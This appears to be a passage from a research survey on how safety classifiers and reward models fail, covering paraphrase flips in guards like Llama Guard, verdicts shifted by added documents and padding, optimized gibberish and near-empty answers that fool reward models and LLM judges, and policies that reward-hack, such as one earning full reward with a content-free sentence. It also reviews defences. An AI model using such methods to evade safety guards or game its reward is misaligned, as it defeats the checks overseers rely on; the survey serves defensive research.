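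Some of the paraphrases are probably bad, because the same 4-billion-parameter model wrote and checked them. Pinneri and Louizos tested the checker on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a rating of 4 or more. Accepting only the pairs it was most confident about raised this to 92%, but the checker then found just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. The 64% figure may understate the checker's accuracy in the experiment, because pairs written as paraphrases are more likely to be equivalent than pairs from a benchmark. Most of the pairs it wrongly accepted were also close in meaning, with ratings between 3 and 4.

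Some of the published rewordings change the meaning. In one, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access," and the larger Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. Only the new sentence allows authorized people in. The original was also harmless, so the flip corrected a mistaken "unsafe" label. A label flip rate can't distinguish corrections from new errors because it doesn't use the true labels.

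### Rewordings that people checked

A set of refusals that Pinneri and Louizos wrote and checked by hand avoids the problem of bad paraphrases. They attached each refusal to many prompts and scored the results with the larger Llama Guard. Every wording averaged at least 0.95, but 12 of the 19 alternative wordings differed from the reference refusal by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that." averaged 0.98 but scored almost 0 on at least one prompt.

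These guards are supposed to judge only the answer, but the prompt evidently affects the score too. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured this effect by pairing each of 250 safe answers once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt increased the share of answers flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It made almost no difference to ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and judging answers. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore occur because the guard is already close to flagging the prompt, so a less explicit refusal is enough to change the verdict.

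*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested larger changes of style. A language model rewrote 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news or a story. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. When the answers were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench benchmark's classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%. Bullet points made very little difference.

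Llama Guard 3 8B missed two of the 50 harmful answers before they were rewritten as stories and one afterwards, so at most three of its verdicts on them, or 6%, changed. This is far below the 50% that Pinneri and Louizos found for the same model. The gap could be because Eiras and colleagues tried only one rewrite per style rather than a whole set, and because their harmful answers were probably more blatant than the short statements in the ToxiGen experiment. A sample of 50 is also small, though larger than 18.

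### Added documents

Many assistants look up documents and add them to the user's request before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A guard that checks the combined text receives the original request unchanged, along with thousands of characters of other material. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured how often the added text changes the guard's verdict. They added five relevant Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. They tested three generations of Llama Guard and two sizes of GPT-oss, an open-weights language model that they instructed to act as a guard.

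When the guards judged requests, the added passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, from 3% for the least affected guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Of these flips, 72% made a correct verdict wrong, and the rest corrected a wrong one. For Llama Guard 4, about nine in ten flips made a correct verdict wrong, so the passages alone caused it to miss about a fifth of all the harmful requests.

To test guards on answers, She and colleagues kept each answer fixed and added the passages only to the request. Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases. These answers had no true labels, so the researchers labelled 150 flipped answers by hand, 30 for each guard, and found 64% harmful. The share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. A guard's stability on requests was a poor guide to its stability on answers. GPT-oss-20B flipped most often on answers, at about 15%, although it had been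 the second most stable guard on requests. Llama Guard 4, the least stable on requests, was the most stable of the Llama Guards on answers.

The encyclopedia passages seem to make a guard less likely to flag any request, which reduces false alarms on safe requests but causes misses on harmful ones. On 1,569 safe requests, many of which sound dangerous, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but only 33% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The effect is more like raising the flagging threshold than adding random noise.

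Adding one passage caused most of the flips, and adding up to ten caused few more. Random passages caused fewer flips than relevant ones in three of the five guards that judged requests, but more in Llama Guard 4. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the flip rate on requests for three of the five guards, but for four of the five it increased the share of flips that were harmful.

A guard should still consider relevant context, because it can change what counts as harmful. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 safety judges new information or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or definition differed from their prior views. This is the opposite problem from that of the guards given Wikipedia passages, which were too easily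 influenced by irrelevant text.

### Benign padding

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured how detection accuracy falls as harmless text is added after a harmful prompt. Their detector, HERALD, reads the hidden states of the language model that is about to answer, which are the vectors that represent each token at each layer. At each layer, HERALD computes how closely the last token's hidden state aligns with a "harmful" direction learned from labelled prompts. A very small network then classifies the prompt from these values across the layers.

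The researchers appended harmless tokens to jailbreak prompts and recorded the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that it flags. The table gives the results for one 8-billion-parameter model, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Harmless tokens appended | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 86.3 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 81.5 |
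| Variant using the highest value across layers | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 83.8 |

The standard detector lost 1.3 points with 50 tokens of padding and 4.8 with 200. After padding, the last token belongs to the harmless text, so its hidden state contains less information about the request. It still contains some, because the model computes each hidden state from all the earlier tokens, which may explain why the decline is gradual. The variant lost only 2.1 points with 200 tokens of padding, but it scored 0.4 points lower than the standard detector on unpadded prompts.

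These losses don't measure how often predictions flip, because opposite flips can partly cancel out in an F1 score, as they do in ranking accuracy. The experiment also used ordinary padding, so it doesn't show what effect carefully chosen padding could have.

The position of the padding also affects how accurate ordinary guards are. Lek and colleagues placed a harmful phrase at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and added uninformative filler. Several guards that process text from left to right lost accuracy sharply when the phrase came early in a long prompt, as it does when padding is appended. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, which processes text in both directions, stayed close to its best accuracy.

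Padding and local rewording test different weaknesses. Rewording replaces the words that signal harm, while padding keeps those words but changes their position and their share of the text. A model can resist one and be vulnerable to the other, as two toy detectors show. The first gives every token a harm value between 0 and 1 and averages them. In a 50-token request, replacing one token can change the average by at most 0.02, but adding 50 harmless tokens with a value of 0 cuts an average of 0.8 to 0.4. The second detector takes the highest value of any token. Padding can't lower that maximum, but if the request has only one alarming word, replacing it might reduce the maximum from 1 to 0.

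Long padding is also a large change in edit distance, since appending 200 tokens takes 200 insertions. A certificate for a safety classifier that covers only a few edits therefore doesn't cover long padding, even when the padding is harmless.

### What the threshold adds

A flip rate depends on how far an edit moves the scores and how many scores are close to the threshold. In the following invented example, a higher score means more harmful, as is usual. Suppose each classifier scores 100 harmful texts, and rewording moves every score by a fixed amount, up or down with equal probability.

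| Classifier | Change from rewording | Scores before rewording | Threshold | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 30 between 0.50 and 0.55, the rest above 0.55 | 0.5 | 15 |
| B | 0.30 | all above 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | all above 0.85 | 0.8 | 50 |

Classifier B is six times as sensitive to rewording as classifier A, but at a threshold of 0.5, rewording flips none of B's verdicts. If a developer raises the threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, rewording flips half of B's verdicts. Comparing two classifiers by flip rate can therefore make the more sensitive one look more stable.

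Pinneri and Louizos group texts by score, which separates close calls from confident ones but makes the grouping depend on the scale of the scores. Their appendix shows this with temperature scaling, a correction for overconfident scores that converts a score p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts the result back. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, but no score crosses 0.5, so every verdict at that threshold stays the same.

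With T = 5, the larger Llama Guard's flip rate fell from 50% to 29% in the confidently unsafe group, from 83% to 32% in the ambiguous group, and from 0.25% to 0.05% in the confidently safe group. The average of the three fell from 44.5% to 20.3%. The rescaling changed no verdicts and lowered these rates only by moving texts, both stable and flipping, from the outer groups into the ambiguous one.

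The same rescaling would change the scores of the two refusals from 0.98 and 0.41 to 0.69 and 0.48. The gap would shrink from 0.57 to 0.20, which would make the guard look much smoother, but the second refusal would still fall on the wrong side of 0.5. The first refusal's margin would also shrink, from 0.48 to 0.19, and a smaller score change is an improvement only if the margins don't shrink with it.

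Many guards have the opposite problem, with scores crowded at the ends of the scale. When Lek and colleagues revealed XSTest prompts to guards a tenth at a time, adding a single fragment often raised the estimated probability of harm from low to nearly certain. A score far from the threshold is therefore weak evidence that an edit won't change the verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an extreme case, a guard that reasons before giving its verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so almost any change of verdict moves the score across the whole scale. Such scores also leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches.

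## What optimization finds that random edits miss

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried to fool three leading reward models in two ways. They replaced words in ordinary answers with synonyms, making 100 versions of each answer and keeping those whose scores rose most. They also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a different reward model scored poorly. An attempt succeeded if the target scored the new answer above an ordinary one while human judges preferred the ordinary one.

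| Reward model | Success with synonyms | Success with trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 13% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 18% | 79% |

The judges rated only about 50 answers per method, so each figure is uncertain by several points, but the gap is much larger than that. Part of the gap exists because the attacker could write anything, while synonym swaps stay close to the original answer. The attacker also found different flaws in different reward models. The largest, for example, gave unexpectedly high scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, which suggests that many of these errors arose by chance in a particular model's training.

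### Why random edits miss these errors

A score can stay nearly constant under random edits and still change greatly under chosen ones. Suppose someone makes 100 edits to a text, each edit moves the score up or down by 0.05, and the effects add. If the edits are random, the ups and downs mostly cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.5. If all 100 are chosen to raise the score, it rises by 5. Each edit has the same size of effect in both cases, so testing edits one at a time would find nothing unusual. With real scorers, rare edits can also have large effects, and random testing seldom finds them.

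Ordinary training does little about either problem, because a reward model learns from a tiny and unrepresentative part of all possible strings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that good predictions on that part do not guarantee good predictions on the texts that optimization finds.

Researchers can score every possible answer when answers are only one token long. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. In the smallest model, the best token scored 4.6 and the worst scored −9.6 or lower. Any two one-token answers are one substitution apart, so this model's Lipschitz constant is at least 14 points per edit. Much of that range is legitimate, since the words mean different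 things. There are about 17 quadrillion possible three-token answers, so Christian and colleagues switched to a gradient-guided search, which found an ungrammatical answer that scored 9.4, about twice as much as the best single token.

### Policy training as a search

Developers who train a language model against a reward model are running a search for high scores, whether or not they mean to find errors. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many developers also subtract β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the starting model. The best possible policy under this penalty has a simple form, which *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, uses to predict what training will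 amplify:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the starting model writes a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, and this answer scores 20 points higher than every other answer. The ideal policy writes it about 2% of the time with β = 2 and 99.8% of the time with β = 1. A tester who sampled a thousand answers from the starting model would almost certainly not have seen it.

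*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that selection works in a similar way. If software generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, an error with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in about 10% of batches and is then selected. According to work by Gao and colleagues, summarized in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the reward model's score and true quality grows predictably as optimization gets stronger.

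A scorer's average error is a poor guide to how much harm the scorer does in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes two experiments that illustrate this. In one, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a policy's final accuracy in mathematics only from 75.9% to 72.0%, because the policy couldn't learn to trigger the errors. In the other, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers that contained one particular word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

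An error can affect training only if the policy produces the text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with language-model judges that compare a mathematical answer with a reference solution. For each of 14 types of empty or meaningless answer, they multiplied the rate at which the policy wrote it before training by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first type it exploited was the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that type in only six of those runs.

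The original policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so Lyu and colleagues had to add examples to its earlier training. Without them, 300 steps of training produced no exploitation, even against the most vulnerable judge, though a longer run might have produced some.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, using a fixed mapping to turn its output into gibberish before the reward model scored it. The attacker received only the scores, not the reward model's weights. The targets were two 8-billion-parameter models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and the Llama-based one had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The table gives average scores.

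| Text | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.5 | +8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Optimized gibberish, tokens reinterpreted by another tokenizer | +33.6 | +16.9 |
| Optimized gibberish, vocabulary shuffled | +43.8 | +14.8 |

With the shuffled vocabulary, all 800 test outputs after training scored higher on the Llama-based reward model than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Before training, text produced with the same mapping scored −18.2 on average. Anyone who tested the reward model only on random gibberish would have concluded that it reliably gives gibberish low scores.

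These results show that the reward model can make very large errors, but its score could still change only slightly with each token edit. The outputs could run to 2,048 tokens, so around 2,000 edits may separate one from a GPT-5 answer. A gap of 26 points over 2,000 edits averages only 0.013 points per edit. A reward model with a Lipschitz constant of 0.02 points per edit would be extremely smooth and could still make this error. A scalar head has no built-in maximum, so enough small changes can add up to an error of any size.

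Zhang and colleagues also cut some of the texts short to see where the high score came from. At 1,792 tokens, the average score was about 7, well below that of the GPT-5 answers. The final 256 tokens raised it to more than 30, or by about 0.09 per token, but the measurements are too far apart to show whether the rise was gradual or came from a few tokens.

Ordinary training would probably not reach such text, because Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a formula for the cost. If a policy replaces its usual answer with an answer of probability q in a small fraction α of cases, the KL divergence is about

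α · log(α / q)

while the average reward rises by α times the answer's extra score. In their own search for high-scoring token sequences, the best result was 133 tokens long and had a log-probability of about −1,340, or −10 per token. It scored only 1.9 points more than usual. At the same rate, 2,000 tokens of gibberish would have a log-probability of about −20,000. Even with β as low as 0.01, the penalty would be equivalent to about 200 points, far more than the gibberish gains. Repetitive gibberish would cost less, because a language model expects repetition to continue, so this is only a rough estimate.

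The KL penalty protects much less against short or fluent errors. The meaningless answers in Lyu and colleagues' study had a combined probability of about 1 in 9,200, a log-probability of only −9. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which means roughly that extreme errors are not very rare under the starting model. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. The reward models they sampled appeared to have light tails, but they note that sampling probes extremes inefficiently.

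### Optimized tokens and wide plateaus

*Reward Under Attack* tested smaller changes on process reward models. It used gradients to choose tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to eight competition problems. It added the tokens after the solution for the Skywork models and before it for the Qwen model. The table shows the average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Process reward model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
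|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The 100 tokens that fooled the small Skywork model also raised its scores on eight new problems from 0.31 to 0.92, so their effect did not depend on the particular solutions. The average gain was about 0.007 per token, so even a limit of 0.01 on the effect of each edit would allow the whole increase.

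The larger Skywork model's score barely changed, and the Qwen model's score fell. The researchers attribute the fall to using the lowest step score for Qwen, because raising one step's score can lower another's. But the search was approximate and covered only eight problems, so better tokens may exist.

The researchers then checked whether the high scores were isolated spikes. They varied the added tokens, plotted the scores as a surface, and measured the volume under it. For the small Skywork model, the volume was 1.49 around the 100 optimized tokens and 0.69 around random ones. A taller peak could also produce a larger volume without being wider, but the plots show a broad raised area.

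On such a plateau, the scorer is locally smooth but wrong, because it gives nearby texts similar scores that are all too high. A certificate for one of these texts would prove only that small edits don't remove its inflated score. Averaging the score over slightly altered copies of a text would remove a narrow spike but leave most of a wide plateau.

### Training against process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* also describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. Its summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. In the detailed results, the reward from the small Skywork model rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the contest's 30 problems. The reward from the Qwen model reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy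 fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same introductory sentence, which contained no mathematics and therefore no mathematical error for the reward model to find.

The earlier rephrasing test showed that part of the reward from the Skywork model depended on wording. The starting policy's solutions to the same problems scored 0.25 on average, so the fall from 0.64 to 0.47 after rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training. The other 57% remained, even though the trained policy still solved almost nothing. A reward model that was perfectly stable under paraphrase would therefore probably not have prevented most of this failure.

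The difficulty of the problems may have made the exploitation worse. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited judges only on hard problems. On those problems, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only rewarded one in its group, so it has a large effect on training. A small policy solves very few AIME problems, so it has few correct answers to learn from.

### Near-empty answers

Some language-model judges accept answers with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed and the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They then gave judges ten near-empty answers, such as punctuation marks and generic opening phrases, to questions from five benchmarks, along with the correct answer to each question. The average acceptance rate for the near-empty answers was 81% for Llama 3 70B,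 67% for Qwen2.5 72B, 15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 6% for o1. These judges are too insensitive to edits, since they may still accept a correct solution after almost all of it has been deleted.

Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence, which they labelled as wrong. The original model had accepted 12.6% of near-empty answers on average. Training on the ordinary examples alone brought most of the average improvement, lowering the rate to 1.1%, but the worst case was still 11.5%. Adding the truncated answers mainly helped with the worst case, which fell to 2.9% for the 7-billion-parameter judge, while the average fell to 0.1%. Agreement with human graders stayed about as high as with ordinary examples alone. Newer judges may need less correction, since Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted essentially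 only one of the 14 strings in Lyu and colleagues' audit.

### What a failed search proves

A failed search over added tokens is weak evidence that a reward model is robust. The Qwen process reward model resisted the added tokens but gave a perfect reward to a policy that solved no problems.

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the quality of the search. Chen and colleagues used a search that removed nearly all measured robustness from most deterministic defences. Against one of these defences, it succeeded in 88% of attempts with 100 steps and in 99% with up to 500. When they changed one component of the search at a time, the success rate at 100 steps fell to between 8% and 43%. A tester using the weakest version would have reported 92% robustness for this defence, which has almost none.

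The same caution applies to retrained scorers. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their attacker's answers to a reward model's training data as examples of bad answers, then repeated the process once, after which their attack no longer worked. This shows only that this attacker, with this amount of training, found no more errors. The retraining was still useful in practice, because policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before quality declined.

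Randomized defences make failed searches even less informative. A typical search tries many small edits and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the defence randomly alters the text before scoring it, the same text gets a different score each time. Suppose a detector flags half of the altered copies, and the best available edit would lower this share by 0.01. An estimate from ten copies has a standard error of about 0.16, so the search can't distinguish a useful edit from random variation. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 copies for every candidate edit. Edits that defeat the detector may still exist, and someone with enough computing power could find them. This noise could account for much of the 62% to 88% robustness that Chen and colleagues measured for randomized defences.

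## Training scorers to agree on paraphrases

Developers can make a scorer less sensitive to wording by including paraphrases in its training. The usual technique, consistency regularization, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss whenever the scorer gives a text and its paraphrase different scores. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model this way and tested it on reWordBench. For a prompt x, an answer y with a human grade s, and a paraphrase ỹ of that answer, training minimizes the average of

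(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards agreement. The constant α sets the weight of agreement, and Wu and colleagues mostly used α = 10. Plain data augmentation instead treats the paraphrase as one more graded example:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

Both losses are zero when both texts score exactly s, but the consistency loss penalizes a disagreement between the two scores much more than an error they share. Suppose the grade is 3. If both texts score 4, the augmentation loss is 2 and the consistency loss is 1. If the original scores 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5, the augmentation loss falls to 0.5, but the consistency loss rises to 10.25.

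A scorer can also reduce the penalty by compressing its scores, without learning anything about meaning. Suppose it matches the grades perfectly, the grades have variance V, the average squared gap between the scores of a text and its paraphrase is G, and the penalty has weight α. Multiplying every score's distance from the average by c changes the loss to (1 − c)²V + αc²G, which is lowest at c = V / (V + αG). With V = 1, G = 0.05 and α = 10, the best c is two thirds, which shrinks every gap between scores by a third without changing any ranking. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of a better scorer, but compression can't improve the ranking accuracy that reWordBench measures.

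### What the reward model gained and lost

Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 language model on HelpSteer2, a set of graded conversations. They used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase only the answers, because paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials. The table shows ranking accuracy on the original RewardBench items and on the rewritten ones.

| Subset | Training | Original | Rewritten | Drop (points) |
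|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | Augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | Consistency penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | Augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | Consistency penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| | Augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| | Consistency penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
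| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | Augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | Consistency penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The change in the accuracy drop between original and rewritten items overstates the improvement, because the drop also shrinks when accuracy on the originals falls. On Chat, the penalty reduced the drop by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on rewritten items and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On Safety, the drop shrank even though the model became less accurate on both. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because HelpSteer2 contains no explicit safety examples. However, it contains no explicit mathematics or code either, and Reasoning still improved. They give less weight to the losses on original items, since a model can do well on those by overfitting to quirks of the test set.

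The benefit extended to rewrites not used in training. On Chat, the average drop under rewrites other than paraphrasing fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. A larger α also reduced the damage from quoting the better answer before the prompt, which has little in common with paraphrasing. On Chat Hard, however, the drop under paraphrasing barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop under other rewrites fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty may therefore work partly by making the model less sensitive to surface detail in general, rather than by training it to recognize equivalent sentences.

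The more stable reward model also chose somewhat better answers. Wu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They also trained a language model on answers chosen this way. A language-model judge preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. When they counted only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%. Each rate comes from only 100 to 250 pairs and has a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points, so the advantage is small and uncertain. The judge was also the model that wrote the training paraphrases, so it may favor answers in a similar style.

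### Whether the penalty adds anything to the paraphrases

The penalty outperformed augmentation overall in Wu and colleagues' results, but it may not do so in general. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) studies models that control robots from written instructions. Adding a consistency term to training on paraphrased instructions brought no measurable benefit. These models output actions rather than scores, so the result may not carry over to scorers. The experiment included a control that received the same amount of extra training without paraphrases, because extra training alone can reduce sensitivity to wording.

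*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* reports a large improvement but has no such control. Its researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score robot recordings, with a penalty on the variance of the score across paraphrases of the goal. This variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn paraphrases, so the penalty extends Wu and colleagues' idea to larger sets. On the hardest rewrites, the share of recordings that received both a failing and a passing score fell from 20.0% to 5.7%. But the original model had not been trained specifically for this task, and training also reduced its average error from 1.02 to 0.37 on a five-point scale. A dedicated reward model of the same size, trained on robot recordings without the penalty, gave contradictory scores on 8.6% of recordings, and it did slightly better than the penalized model on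 simple synonym changes (3.4% against 4.2%). Ordinary training on the task probably accounts for most of the improvement.

### Consistency training for safety classifiers

A scorer that gives every text the same score is perfectly consistent, so consistency training needs something to keep the scores informative. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that answers questions about medical images was trained only to give the same answer across paraphrases. It learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. The developers then added a loss that penalized wrong answers.

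Pinneri and Louizos wanted to train safety classifiers without human labels, so they used each classifier's own scores as the anchor. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model writes and checks a set of paraphrases, as in the flip-rate test.
2. The classifier scores each version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the method converts the scores to log-odds, which spreads out those crowded near 0 and 1.
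3. It measures how lopsided the converted scores are with Bowley's skewness, (Q1 + Q3 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1), where Q1, Q2 and Q3 are the quartiles. A positive value means that the scores trail off towards the safe end.
4. It chooses one target score for the whole set. The target is the 25th percentile if the scores trail off towards safe, the 75th if they trail off towards unsafe, and the 40th if they are roughly symmetric.
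5. Training minimizes the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between each version's score and the target. It adjusts only a small set of added weights.

Suppose five versions of a text score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Their skewness is about 0.85, so the target is 0.25, and training pushes all five towards "unsafe". Training towards the mean, 0.52, would push all five just over the threshold to "safe", although the classifier had flagged three of them.

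Pinneri and Louizos found that averaging pushed scores upwards. After training towards the mean, some classifiers no longer scored any text as confidently unsafe. This target often gave the lowest flip rates, because a classifier that labels almost everything safe rarely changes its label. But accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell by about 0.7% for the larger classifiers and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Training towards the median also reduced accuracy, while the skew-aware target raised it by 2.75% for the larger classifiers and 2.36% for the smaller ones.

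The skew-aware target is conservative in only one direction. If the five scores were 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the target would be 0.75, and the classifier would learn to pass the two versions it had flagged, whether or not those flags were correct. Without labels, the method can't determine which group of scores is right. In one published example, training raised agreement by spreading a mistake. The score for the harmless sentence "Don't let anyone in" fell from 0.21 to 0.12, and the score for its harmless paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" fell from 0.90 to 0.44, so the flip disappeared only because the classifier now flags both.

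The next table shows each classifier's results before and after skew-aware training. The average flip rate again weights the three score groups equally. The last column covers confidently safe texts rewritten in styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk.

| Classifier | Average flip rate | BeaverTails accuracy | Flips among safe texts, unseen styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
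| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

The fall in the average flip rate proves little by itself, because temperature scaling also lowers flip rates within the score groups without changing any verdicts. For ShieldGemma, it reduced the rate among ambiguous texts from 50% to 3%. The gains in accuracy are better evidence, because temperature scaling can't produce them. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that training changed what the classifiers represent internally, but the gains may have a simpler explanation. If training lowered most scores, the classifiers would flag more texts, which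 could raise accuracy just as a stricter threshold would. Accuracy fell when averaging pushed scores upwards, which fits this explanation. Comparing the old and new classifiers at the same rate of false alarms would help to test it.

Results on the unseen styles were also mixed. After training, flips among confidently unsafe texts became less common for all six classifiers, but flips among confidently safe texts became more common for three, including the larger Llama Guard, whose rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. In these flips, the classifier confidently passes the original wording but labels a paraphrase unsafe. If confidently safe texts make up as large a share of this test as of the original one, the larger Llama Guard made more flips in total after training than before.

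### Teaching the scorer what should change its score

Consistency training uses only examples in which the score should stay the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome that adds examples in which the score should change. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of them while changing as little else as possible. The reward model is trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss to prefer the better version, so giving every answer the same score no longer satisfies the training objective.

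For examples of invariance, Crome doesn't rely on paraphrases. It takes two answers to one question, attaches both to an unrelated question, and labels them as a tie. Neither answer is relevant any more, so differences in length or polish shouldn't matter. If Δ is the gap between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

which is lowest when Δ is 0. This teaches the model to score two irrelevant answers equally, but not to score them low, since giving both a high score also makes Δ zero.

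Srivastava and colleagues prefer these ties to paraphrases because a rewrite meant to change only the style may also change the quality, and because paraphrases cover only a narrow part of the variation in style found in actual use. In their comparison, the unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. The best result on reWordBench came from pairing the better answer with a version of the worse one that a language model had rewritten to match the better answer's content.

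Crome raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares answers in pairs to 87.8%. The model reached 81.2% with standard training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 reWordBench rewrites. Most of its advantage over RRM comes from higher overall accuracy rather than greater stability, since rewriting reduced accuracy by 19.8% of its original value with Crome and by 21.5% with RRM. When a weaker, open-weights model wrote the training examples, rewriting lowered accuracy by 20.6 points with standard training, 17.9 with RRM and about 17.3 with Crome.

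### Limiting extreme scores

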